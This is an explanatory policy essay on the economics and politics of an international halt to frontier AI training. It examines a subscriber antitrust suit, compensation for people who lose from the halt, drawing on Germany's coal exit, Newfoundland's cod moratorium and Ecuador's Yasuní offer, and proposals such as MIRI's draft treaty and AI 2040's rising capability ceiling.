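In September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for safety, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had expressed agreement the same day. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement among competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

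The subscribers claim a forgone gain as an injury. They could still use the models they were paying for, but they claim those models would improve faster without the alleged agreement. Few subscribers would sue individually, because each has little at stake. A class action lets lawyers combine millions of small claims and take a share of any award, so they have a reason to organise people who, by Olson's argument, would not organise themselves.

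The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so their lawsuit does not imply that they want faster AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had also seen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least allow them.

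A halt set by law would mostly avoid this kind of claim, because competition law restricts private agreements and does not stop Congress from limiting an industry. The suit is a greater threat to voluntary slowdowns, which some people hope will come before a treaty. Companies that fear paying damages for slowing down have another reason to leave the decision to governments.

### Present losses and predicted ones

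Governments loosened some of these rules even when companies had not taken a large present loss, although people generally react more strongly to losing something than to missing a gain. Nvidia's charge on the H20 was a present loss, and the US government reversed itself within about three months. But Nvidia also won permission to sell the H200 to China, where it had not been allowed to sell that chip and had taken no comparable loss on it. The EU delayed duties that had not yet begun.

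This probably happened because the companies were persuading officials rather than the public. Voters may never think about lost sales, but a chip company has staff who forecast them and lobbyists who can present the forecast to a minister.

Officials would find it hard to check claims about the economic losses from AI restrictions. Nvidia's charge was a billion dollars smaller than it had first announced, and the reported collapse in Italian programmers' output mostly disappeared in the larger study. Both original figures had already circulated by the time they were corrected. An estimate, made ten years into a halt, of what frontier AI would have added to the economy could be wrong by far more, and no later study could settle it.

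The predicted losses that persuaded governments were all expected fairly soon. Nvidia had customers waiting, and European companies faced a deadline a year away. Fifteen years into a halt, no company would have orders for a model that had never been trained, and the companies that once forecast such sales might have closed or moved into other work. Cloud and chip companies could still make a detailed case for ending it, since they would know how much computing power they had and what it might earn.

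### Competitiveness when every country stops

Companies and politicians in all these disputes argued that a rule would let foreigners get ahead. The argument appeals to people who have no interest in AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a branch of Leading the Future paid about $372,000 to broadcast an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas who went on to win the nomination. The advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI.

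Some economists think it is a mistake to treat countries as economic competitors. Paul Krugman argued in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994) that countries do not compete as companies do, because a country's living standards depend almost entirely on its own productivity. By this reasoning, slow growth in Europe would hurt Europeans whether or not the American economy grew faster. Military power is different, because a country can become less safe just because a rival becomes stronger. This is probably why the competitiveness argument against AI restrictions works best when it mentions China.

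As the polls on pausing AI suggested, a halt that bound every major country would take away much of the force of the argument about foreign competition. Huang could not say that a Chinese company would train the model an American one had given up. The halt would forgo just as much output, but its opponents would have to argue for that output on its own merits.

Governments would still make this argument under a halt, because the halt would affect countries differently. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. European governments might welcome a stop to a race they were losing, or complain that the halt left American companies with the best existing models. Countries would also still compete in permitted AI, and a minister could complain that inspections were slower or stricter at home than in China. That complaint would be smaller than Draghi's, and negotiators might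 be able to address it without allowing any new frontier training.

### Rules made by treaty or after a catastrophe

The existing rules were fairly easy to loosen. The US government eased its policy on the H200 without a vote in Congress, and the same agency imposed and lifted Italy's block. The EU needed the approval of its Parliament and national governments, but this took only about seven months from the Commission's proposal. Under the MIRI draft, a company that persuaded Washington would still need Beijing's agreement.

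A treaty gives limited protection if a government is willing to leave it. In 2002 Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse-gas emissions. In 2011 a different government announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that compliance would cost about C$14 billion, or C$1,600 per family. It also complained that the agreement did not bind the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Canada faced no serious penalty for leaving. A halt that included both of those countries and threatened sanctions would be harder to abandon, but Canada's decision shows that a predicted cost can be enough to end a treaty commitment.

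Memories of a catastrophe can protect a rule for a long time. After thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, Congress separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Regulators gradually weakened the separation, but it lasted until 1999. The rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis were loosened sooner. In 2010 Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks argued that the rules were expensive and held back lending, and in 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in 2023.

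Congress loosened the 2010 rules after eight years, when most voters could still remember the crisis. A halt adopted after an AI disaster might therefore face an effective campaign against it within its first decade, particularly if the industry had survived and nothing else had gone wrong. The campaign's success would depend largely on what people thought had caused the disaster. If a model had escaped its developers' control, it would be hard to argue for training a stronger one. If a criminal had misused a model to attack a power grid, companies could say that better security would prevent another attack, and offer it instead of the halt.

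## Compensating those who lose from a halt

Governments often pay the people who lose from a policy so that they will stop opposing it. When a country lowers its tariffs, for example, its consumers usually save more on imports than its producers lose. The government can tax part of the saving, pay the producers and still leave consumers better off.

The main benefit of a halt would be a lower risk of extinction, which people may value very highly but which would not produce a surplus to fund compensation. The money would have to come from taxes on an economy that was smaller than it would have been with frontier AI. A government could borrow, and there is a case for charging future taxpayers, since they might owe their existence to the halt. But they would also be repaying the debt out of the smaller economy.

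### What a fund could cover

Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year when the halt begins. Its output then grows 2% a year, and would have grown 3% with frontier AI. The government pays $50 billion in equal instalments over ten years to cover adjustment losses. Covering forgone gains would require paying people the difference between their incomes and what they would have earned without the halt.

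| Year of the halt | Output | Cost of the fixed fund, as a share of output | Cost of matching the forgone gain for a tenth of the population | For everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,104 billion | 0.45% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | $1,219 billion | 0.41% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 20 | $1,486 billion | Nothing | 2.2% | 22% |
| 30 | $1,811 billion | Nothing | 3.4% | 34% |

The fixed fund becomes easier to afford and then ends. A government cannot compensate everyone for forgone gains, because taxing people 34% of output and handing it back would leave them no better off. It could compensate a tenth of the population, but by year thirty this would cost about the same share of output as the United States spends on defence. It would also have trouble choosing whom to compensate, because a worker can prove past earnings from a lost job with an old payslip but has no record of what they would have earned from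 a model that no company trained.

Compensation is therefore much better suited to adjustment losses. These losses also cause most of the pressure to end a halt in its first few years, when its opponents would probably be strongest.

### Germany's coal regions and nuclear operators

In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038. The government promises the mining regions up to €40 billion over that period, according to its *Billions for structural improvements*. Enerdata reports that up to €14 billion goes to the states and that the federal government invests the other €26 billion in projects such as transport links and research institutes. The commission that planned the exit also recommended an allowance to support miners aged 58 and over until their pensions began, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Coal Commission Final Report* describes. Power companies receive separate payments,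 and one of them, LEAG, may get up to €1.75 billion, according to osna.fm's *EU Approves Billions for German Coal Phase-Out*.

*Germany bids farewell to coal*, by the Polish think tank OSW, treats time and money as the key to winning acceptance of the coal exit in the mining regions. The premiers of three eastern states won far-reaching concessions on both. But the money arrived slowly. *German lignite mining regions have only used small part of €40bln support* (Wettengel, 2023) reports that the regions had used only €659 million of a €41.09 billion budget by the end of 2022, because officials first had to write rules for allocating it. Clean Energy Wire's *First stocktake of just transition funding in Germany's coal regions* puts the amount at €16.3 billion, which probably includes money that the government had promised to projects but not yet paid.

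It is also unclear how much the money will achieve. The government set up 16 public authorities in the regions or moved them there, which created about 2,140 jobs. Clean Energy Wire reports that the ifo Institute, an economic research group, found that many of the projects proposed in the east would make towns nicer to live in but do little for their economies. In the 2025 federal election the Alternative for Germany, which wants to keep coal power, came first in all three eastern mining states. The party did well across eastern Germany for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about coal, but the payments did not make the regions loyal to the parties that had agreed to them.

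Germany paid its nuclear operators much less. In 2016 its constitutional court upheld the decision to leave nuclear power but ruled that the government owed the companies for some of their losses. These included investments they made in the few months when the law promised their reactors a longer life, and some of the electricity that an earlier law had entitled them to generate. The court did not require compensation for the profits they had expected from the longer life. In 2021 the government settled with four companies for about €2.4 billion. More than half went to the Swedish company Vattenfall, which dropped an international arbitration claim for a larger sum.

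The settlement with Germany's nuclear operators was smaller than the low estimate of what the nuclear exit costs the public in a single year, €3 billion. The operators could negotiate over a few identifiable losses, while most of the public cost was extra deaths from air pollution. Compensating a small group with large losses can be far cheaper than covering a policy's whole cost, and it may be enough to stop an organised campaign. When the energy crisis came a year after the settlement, the operators were not pressing to keep their reactors open.

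### Newfoundland's cod fishery

On 2 July 1992 Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland because the fish had nearly disappeared. The federal government expected to reopen it after two years. A month after the closure, the government began an income support programme for which about 28,000 fishers and fish-plant workers were eligible, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador. It also paid 876 fishers to give up their licences.

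The payments replaced what most recipients had earned. According to Government of Canada figures, the median recipient's income was C$14,668 in the four years before the closure and C$16,609 in the first year of aid, not adjusted for inflation.

But the cod did not recover, and in 1994, after closures elsewhere in Atlantic Canada, the government started a second programme, with C$1.9 billion for about 40,000 people over five years. More people qualified than it had expected. According to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, in 1996 it cut other parts of the programme to keep making income payments, and said that the aid would stop when the money ran out, perhaps a year early. Only 3% of the budget had been for economic development in the affected towns. The Auditor General told the House of Commons of Canada that the country had spent more than C$3 billion and that the industry's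 critical problems remained. In 1998 the government announced a final package of C$730 million, which included early retirement and more licence buyouts.

The closure lasted until June 2024, although the government allowed some small-scale inshore fishing for much of that time. It then reopened the commercial fishery with a limit of 18,000 tonnes, less than a tenth of the catch in the late 1980s. So a ban on people's main source of income stayed in place for 32 years, about as long as a halt would need to last, and for most of that time the government paid the fishers no special income support.

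Newfoundland's cod moratorium offers limited encouragement for an AI halt, because the fishers could see that there were few cod to catch and so had little to gain from resuming. Many of them switched to crab and shrimp, which soon earned the industry more than cod had. Others left, and the province lost about a tenth of its population in the 1990s. People might also find other work during an AI halt, but many would believe that ending it would give them a very valuable technology.

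The House of Commons of Canada's *FISH Committee Report* notes that in 1992 it was widely accepted that fishing could resume by 1994. A government that presented an AI halt as a short pause might similarly budget for two or three years and then have to ask voters for more money. If it admitted at the start that the halt would last decades, it could spend more on moving people into other work, but fewer voters might agree to the halt.

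### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

A halt would also impose losses on whole countries, and some might demand payment for joining. Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, made a similar request in 2007. He offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, one of the most biodiverse places on Earth, if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador then expected to earn from the oil.

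To safeguard donors, the plan gave certificates to those who contributed at least $50,000 and required Ecuador to return their money if it ever drilled, as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013) explains. But by August 2013 donors had promised the international fund only $52 million and deposited $10 million, which was less than 0.3% of the target. Italy had promised $44 million of the $52 million but paid less than a tenth of its pledge. Gudrun Kopp, a state secretary in Germany's development ministry, had objected that paying into such a fund would set a precedent that "could ultimately prove very costly". Some donors also doubted Correa's commitment because Ecuador was expanding oil production elsewhere in the Amazon.

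While Ecuador was collecting the money, higher oil prices raised the estimated forgone revenue from $7.2 billion to more than $10 billion. The target stayed at $3.6 billion, so meeting it would have covered only about a third of the loss. PBS (2013) reported that when Correa ended the plan in August 2013, he complained that Ecuador had asked for shared responsibility, not charity. Drilling began in 2016.

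Ecuadorians later voted to give up the oil without compensation, but the government, which depended on the revenue, was slow to stop production. In a 2023 referendum, 58.95% chose to leave the oil in the ground, and a year later the government closed the first of 247 wells, according to Morales (2024), in *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero en amazónico Parque Nacional*. The field was still producing in September 2026, when a blown fuse shut down 161 wells and reduced output by about 25,000 barrels, according to Silva (2026), in *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*.

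International payments have worked better under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rich members have paid billions of dollars into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals. The treaty sets each country's contribution, so the fund does not rely on donations. The fund pays the cost of switching, which ends when the switch is complete. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the market for the main chemicals was only about $10 billion. Nvidia now earns more than ten times that in a quarter. A similar fund for AI could help a country adapt its data centres to the rules, but it could not replace decades of faster growth.

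### Whether the law would require payment

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. It is less clear when the government must pay for only restricting how owners use their property. The most relevant case for a halt is the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had banned nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to keep the lake clear. Landowners argued that a ban on all economic use of their land, however brief, automatically entitled them to payment.

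The court disagreed by six votes to three. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it had ruled that a government must pay if a regulation permanently destroys all the value of someone's land. The rule would not cover a 95% loss. In the Tahoe case, the majority reasoned that a temporary ban could not destroy all of the land's value, because the value would return when the ban ended. The majority said courts should therefore consider the circumstances, including the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the length of the ban. It accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

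Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. Counting later restrictions, he found that the owners had been unable to build for almost six years, while the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. If he was right that the distinction between temporary and permanent bans is tenuous, a government could avoid paying compensation by calling any ban temporary.

A halt of decades would test the majority's reasoning, because chips, unlike land, do not regain their value. At the wear rate Epoch AI assumes, a company would have almost none of its original chips left after thirty years. But its loss would not be total, because it could use them for permitted work in the meantime. In *Lucas* the court also warned that owners of movable property should expect new rules that might make it worthless. Companies that bought chips after governments had started to negotiate a halt could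 hardly claim that it surprised them.

American courts would therefore probably not require compensation for a halt that left chips in private hands, though nobody can be sure. If the government seized the chips, it would almost certainly have to pay. If it banned all use of a model that a company had already trained, the company might also have a good claim, since trade secrets can count as property. The company would have little claim to profits from a model it had not yet trained. American law thus separates adjustment losses from forgone gains much as the German court did.

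The majority in the Tahoe case worried that if officials had to pay for every delay, they would rush their plans or give up on moratoria, and landowners would hurry to build before a plan took effect. A promise of compensation can also cause a rush. In *The Taking of Land* (1984), the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that owners who expect full payment may invest too much in property the government is likely to take. An AI company that expected the government to buy its chips at cost would have no reason to stop ordering them. The government could reduce this problem by paying only for chips bought before a certain date.

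### Buying chips and data centres

The draft agreements for a halt do not require governments to buy anything. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, if inspectors could monitor them, according to the notes on chip consolidation from If Anyone Builds It. Some owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site but could keep using them remotely. Barnett and Scher list tax breaks, lighter regulation, sanctions and legal compulsion among the ways governments could bring computing power under central control.

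Leaving the chips in private hands would be cheap, but the cloud companies would still have a reason to campaign for new training. A buyout would remove much of that reason. At the draft agreement's price for H100 chips, a data centre's stock of 100,000 would cost $3.1 billion. If the government then destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that left the halt might need a decade or more to rebuild. That delay would make resuming much less valuable. Scher and colleagues nevertheless chose not to have the chips destroyed, to limit the cost and preserve safe uses of AI.

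If the government kept the chips, it would own an asset that quickly lost value. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection to a proposed government reserve of chips, and adds that the purchases would raise prices for everyone else. At Epoch AI's rate of wear, only about a sixth of the hardware would be left after five years.

An auction could keep the cost of compensation down. Germany used auctions to close hard-coal power stations, and paid the owners who asked for the least. The first round, in 2020, closed about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million. Data-centre owners with old chips or few customers might make similarly low bids.

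Buying out the chips in data centres would satisfy the centres' owners and the banks that lent to them, but it wouldn't help Nvidia, which has already sold those chips and would lose the orders for their replacements. To compensate Nvidia, a government would have to estimate sales that never took place and keep paying for as long as the halt lasted.

### Paying workers and regions

Workers would be among the cheapest groups to compensate. Giving each of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies $1 million a year for ten years would cost $50 billion. Goldman Sachs attributes 319,000 construction jobs to data centres, and giving each of those workers $50,000 would cost about $16 billion.

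Payments to researchers could also make the halt safer by keeping people with dangerous knowledge from working for a country outside it. In the 1990s the United States and its partners funded civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists for this reason. The money would satisfy researchers who mainly wanted a secure income and interesting work, but not those who expected tens of millions of dollars from company shares or believed that AI would cure cancer.

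Construction workers and their unions would probably prefer new projects to cash, but cash would arrive sooner. Canada started paying fishers within a month, while Germany's regional programme had spent less than 2% of its budget after more than two years. The delay did little harm in Germany because the mines were still open, but under the MIRI draft companies would have only 120 days to consolidate their chips. A sensible government would therefore start with income support and give towns such as Jay, the former mill town in Maine, longer to find other employers.

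### Paying investors

Investors would be much harder to compensate. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, AI companies immediately lose $15.8 trillion in market value, about half of what the United States produces in a year. Compensating investors fully would be a huge transfer to the wealthy people who own most shares.

Capped payments would be more realistic. In McCluskey's scenario, the median American family with shares would lose $9,200 after a year. Paying that amount to every family with shares would cost about $700 billion, or slightly over 2% of annual output. This would satisfy many people worried about their pensions, but it would hardly matter to founders and large funds, who can pay for a campaign by themselves.

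A government could also pay investors each year of the halt, so that they would lose the payments if it ended. In McCluskey's scenario, chip companies initially lose about $4.5 trillion in value. If shareholders expected to recover all of that when the halt ended, the payments would have to be worth the same amount for them not to prefer ending it. At the scenario's 7% interest rate, this would cost about $315 billion a year, or 1% of US output, for the chip companies alone. The figure would be much lower if AI shares had fallen before the halt, but voters might still object to paying chip investors more each year than the government spends on many public services.

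### Permitted AI as payment in kind

Some of those who lose from a halt might accept AI services instead of money. Scher compares this with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear power as a sort of compensation. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

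Giving other countries access to existing AI models would be fairly cheap. Once a company has trained a model, it pays only for the chips and electricity to run it, and cloud companies could earn money by serving foreign customers. The offer would appeal most to countries with few chips and little prospect of training a frontier model, since they would get something useful immediately in return for giving up a gain they might never have made. The United States would find it much less appealing because it already has the best models and would give up its lead.

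Countries would also value access to AI less if they could get it without joining the coalition. Anyone can download many existing models, so the coalition would have to offer computing power, technical help or unreleased models. This access would lose value as chips wore out or as people came to take it for granted.

Civilian nuclear help has sometimes made weapons easier to build. India used a research reactor from Canada to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, despite promising to use it only for peaceful purposes. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes. AI chips have the same problem, since a chip that runs an old model can often help train a new one. The coalition could keep the chips in its own data centres and let members use them remotely,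 but some governments would resent depending on Washington or Beijing for a service that either could switch off.

### Whether the payments would last

A lump sum is hard for later governments to take back, but it gives the recipient no reason to defend the halt afterwards. A cloud company could sell its chips to the government, then use the money to campaign for the right to buy new ones. Annual payments that stopped when the halt ended would give recipients that reason, but a later government could cut them, as Canada did when its budget proved too small.

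The United States has shown that a government can keep paying people not to do something. Since 1985 it has paid owners of environmentally sensitive farmland to leave it unplanted, under contracts of 10 to 15 years. But the area covered peaked at 36.8 million acres in 2007 and had fallen by more than a third by 2020. Crop prices had risen, so many farmers could earn more by planting, and Congress had also lowered the programme's acreage limit. Payments to AI companies would face the same difficulty if the value of resuming grew during the halt, for instance because of a compute overhang.

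Governments could make both sides' promises more credible by putting the money in an international trust at the start. A country that left the halt would lose its share, much as Ecuador would have had to refund its donors. This could work only if the share were large enough to influence a country's decision. Ecuador had about $10 million at stake in the international fund when it chose to pursue oil worth roughly a thousand times as much.

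Recipients may also defend their own part of a bargain more than its purpose. When a new German government wanted to bring the end of coal power forward to 2030, the premiers of eastern states insisted on the 2038 date they had negotiated. In Newfoundland, the main fishers' union objected to the full reopening of the fishery in 2024. Inshore fishers had been allowed a small catch during the closure, and the union feared that large offshore boats would return and take some of the fish. Income support had ended 25 years earlier, but the inshore fishers' protected share of the catch still gave them a reason to defend the restrictions.

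## Permitting existing and narrow AI during a halt

Besides compensating people for the gains they forgo, governments could let companies keep running existing models, build new narrow systems, or train better general models under a slowly rising ceiling. Any of these would reduce the forgone gains, but would also keep part of the AI industry in business, and that industry might campaign to end the remaining restrictions.

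### Getting more from existing models

The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, and on Arnon's assumptions they could still deliver about 60% of AI's long-run gain. Much of this would come from reorganising work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and reached about half only around 1920. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after they redesigned their factories around many small motors.

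Even fairly weak models can raise productivity when a company builds them into its work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* that about 5,000 customer-support workers solved roughly 15% more problems an hour with an assistant built on a version of GPT-3. Companies now have far better models, and there is no good estimate of how much those models could still raise productivity.

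This kind of gain can run out. US labour productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, when companies were learning to use computers and the internet, and fell back about ten years later even though computers kept improving. Firms might run out of new uses for models frozen by a halt even sooner. But most firms have barely started using these models, so the gains could also arrive slowly and last for decades.

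### New narrow systems

The MIRI draft's limits on computation apply to narrow AI too, but the agreement's technical body could exempt fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The body could approve medium-sized training runs in those fields by default, or allow larger ones under supervision. The treaty in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also allows some AI that stays far from superintelligence, under international supervision and only for countries that have joined.

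The exemptions would matter in biology. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, few enough that it would need no approval. DeepMind used it to predict more than 200 million structures, and two of AlphaFold 2's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 operations. Without an exemption, the draft would ban another model of that size.

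Self-driving cars show how much one successful narrow system might add. Driving jobs are roughly 3% of American employment and pay somewhat less than average, so replacing every driver would save at most about 1.5% of GDP, or 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over thirty years. The gain in safety could be worth as much again. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If deaths fell by the same proportion nationwide, 34,000 fewer people would die each year. At the US government's usual value of about $13 million per life, that would be worth roughly $440 billion a year. Waymo's record comes mostly from a few cities with good weather, so the real figure would probably be lower.

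In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google solved five of six in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and by 2026 general models were solving famous open research problems.

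This pattern would make exemptions hard to write. A model that predicts protein shapes or steers a car has obvious limits to what it can do, but one that is very good at mathematics and programming would also be good at AI research, which the draft would restrict. Narrow systems can also depend on general ones. Waymo has built a research model for driving on top of Google's Gemini, and a halt would leave Waymo without better versions of Gemini to build on.

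### Aguirre's tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a looser rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would stop companies from building those and encourage "tool AI" that is high in only one or two of the three. AlphaFold would qualify because it is highly capable but does one job and doesn't act on its own. Aguirre expects such tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, including medical advances.

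Aguirre would also limit training to about 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and cap how fast a system can run. These limits would permit much more than the MIRI draft, and perhaps more than he intends. Under the default settings of Epoch AI's GATE model, a system at Aguirre's limit that could reason for longer would be within about a factor of ten of the point where automation takes off. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would close that gap in about two years. Preventing the takeoff would then depend mostly on Aguirre's rule against combining the three qualities, and regulators would have to judge how autonomous or general a system was.

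The rule could also take away products people already use. Coding agents work across many subjects and carry out long tasks on their own, so a strict regulator might require companies to weaken them. People who use these agents would then experience an adjustment loss.

### Whether most of the value is in broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, made the most direct case against relying on narrow AI. (Barnett also worries that a pause would never end.) They argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the whole economy, and comparatively little from speeding up research. By their account, private research and development explains only a small part of past growth in American productivity, less than investment in equipment and buildings does. They also argued that researchers have to run experiments, handle equipment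 and coordinate with colleagues as well as reason, so an AI that could replace them could replace most other workers too.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, a halt that permitted AI for medicine and science would still forgo most of the gain. The driving estimate supports this conclusion, because it would take dozens of successes as large as driverless cars to match one percentage point of extra growth for thirty years, and a company would have to develop each of them separately. A general model is expensive to train, but it can then do thousands of jobs, including many too small to justify a system of their own.

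One reply is that figures for private research understate its value, because other companies and countries copy the results. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) that a dollar spent on innovation returns at least four dollars to society even on conservative assumptions, and possibly more than twenty. GDP also leaves out most of the value of living longer. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel calculated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) that Americans' longer lives between 1970 and 2000 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, around half of GDP at the time. Narrow AI that produced medical gains on that scale would be worth far more than it added to GDP.

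Erdil and Barnett still seem right about output, but voters would not miss all of it equally. A halt with generous exemptions for medicine would withhold the job-threatening AI that many voters fear and allow the kind that most welcome. Investors would be much less satisfied, since the large profits they hope for depend on replacing labour.

### If permitted AI supplied half of the growth

The 2% growth rate in the growth-gap formula already included any gains from permitted AI. To isolate those gains, suppose instead that an economy would grow 2% a year without any gains from AI, and 3% or 7% with unrestricted AI. In three separate cases, permitted AI supplies none of the extra growth, half of it throughout the halt, or half of it for only ten years.

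| Unrestricted growth | Contribution of permitted AI | Output gap after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 10% | 22% | 34% |
| 3% | Half | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 3% | Half, for ten years | 5% | 16% | 28% |
| 7% | None | 61% | 160% | 320% |
| 7% | Half | 27% | 60% | 103% |
| 7% | Half, for ten years | 27% | 104% | 230% |

In the 3% case, ten good years only reduce the final gap from 34% to 28%. Those years matter more politically, because they are when investors and companies would probably oppose a halt most strongly.

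The halt could be in danger when the benefits of permitted AI run out. While permitted AI supplies half of the extra growth, resuming a year sooner would raise later income by about 0.5%. Once the benefits end, that gain doubles to about 1%. Growth would also fall from 2.5% to 2% in year eleven, which would give voters a comparison, though they might take years to notice a drop of half a point. In the 7% case, growth would fall from 4.5% to 2%. Voters would easily notice that, and the halt's opponents could simply blame the halt. The first enhanced researchers would then still be at least fourteen years from starting work.

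A government could try to avoid this by releasing permitted AI gradually, for instance by approving narrow systems one field at a time. It could also allow slightly better general models every few years, which leads to the third design.

### AI 2040 and its rising ceiling

The most detailed plan for a rising ceiling is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes a better outcome year by year. In its main path, called Plan A, the world delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

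Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and search for existing ones. The plan's creators think this search would find about 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries then move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs then work on alignment inside secure data centres, while others work in the wider economy.

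Plan A would make all AI research public, so rivals could copy any discovery and companies would have less reason to race. Governments would slow work on algorithms, and most progress would come from adding chips, which inspectors can count. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what it was doing. Rodriguez and Cox note that there would be no single global regulator.

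According to Alexander, output in this story rises by double-digit and then triple-digit percentages each year. AI takes over most office work, and the US government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. By comparison, the extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, has GDP 32% higher by 2030. Several critics called Plan A's growth far too optimistic. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a largely sympathetic review, concedes that it may be but argues that the plan would survive slower growth.

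The technical parts might work, but the politics would be harder, because Plan A replaces forgone gains with a large adjustment loss. If AI eliminated most office jobs and growth reached only 5%, a government could not pay anything close to the promised dividend. People who had lost their jobs might then turn against the deal and demand a lower ceiling rather than a higher one.

It is also unclear how governments would agree on the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how countries would monitor and threaten to destroy each other's chips, but not how they would jointly decide which uses to permit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds more generally that nobody has settled under what conditions limits should be relaxed. If the ceiling rises over time, the United States and China have to agree repeatedly on something they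 both care about. Even a fixed ceiling has to survive attempts to change it.

### The odds of collapse and the case against a shutdown

*AI 2040* also considers a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S. According to the AI Futures Project, the main downside is the likelihood that the deal would eventually break down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If a halt faced the same risk every decade, it would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years intact, and a 10% to 18% chance of lasting until the first enhanced researchers started work, 25 to 33 years in.

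These figures are judgements, and the risk might well change over time. A deal that had lasted ten years, for example, might face less opposition and have inspectors who were trusted.

The same author guesses that the chance of a great future would be 95% under a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50% under a crude ten-year limit on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% assumes the plan goes well, so it leaves out much of the risk of collapse. The author thinks the crude limit would probably be better than nothing, but worries that an early or badly run pause could use up the political will for a better one.

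Alexander gives four reasons for moving faster than a shutdown would allow. The deal might collapse. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would improve until almost anyone could train one. And the world would go without AI's help against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Only the improvement in chips and algorithms has much to do with economics, because stopping it might require a general slowdown in economic progress.

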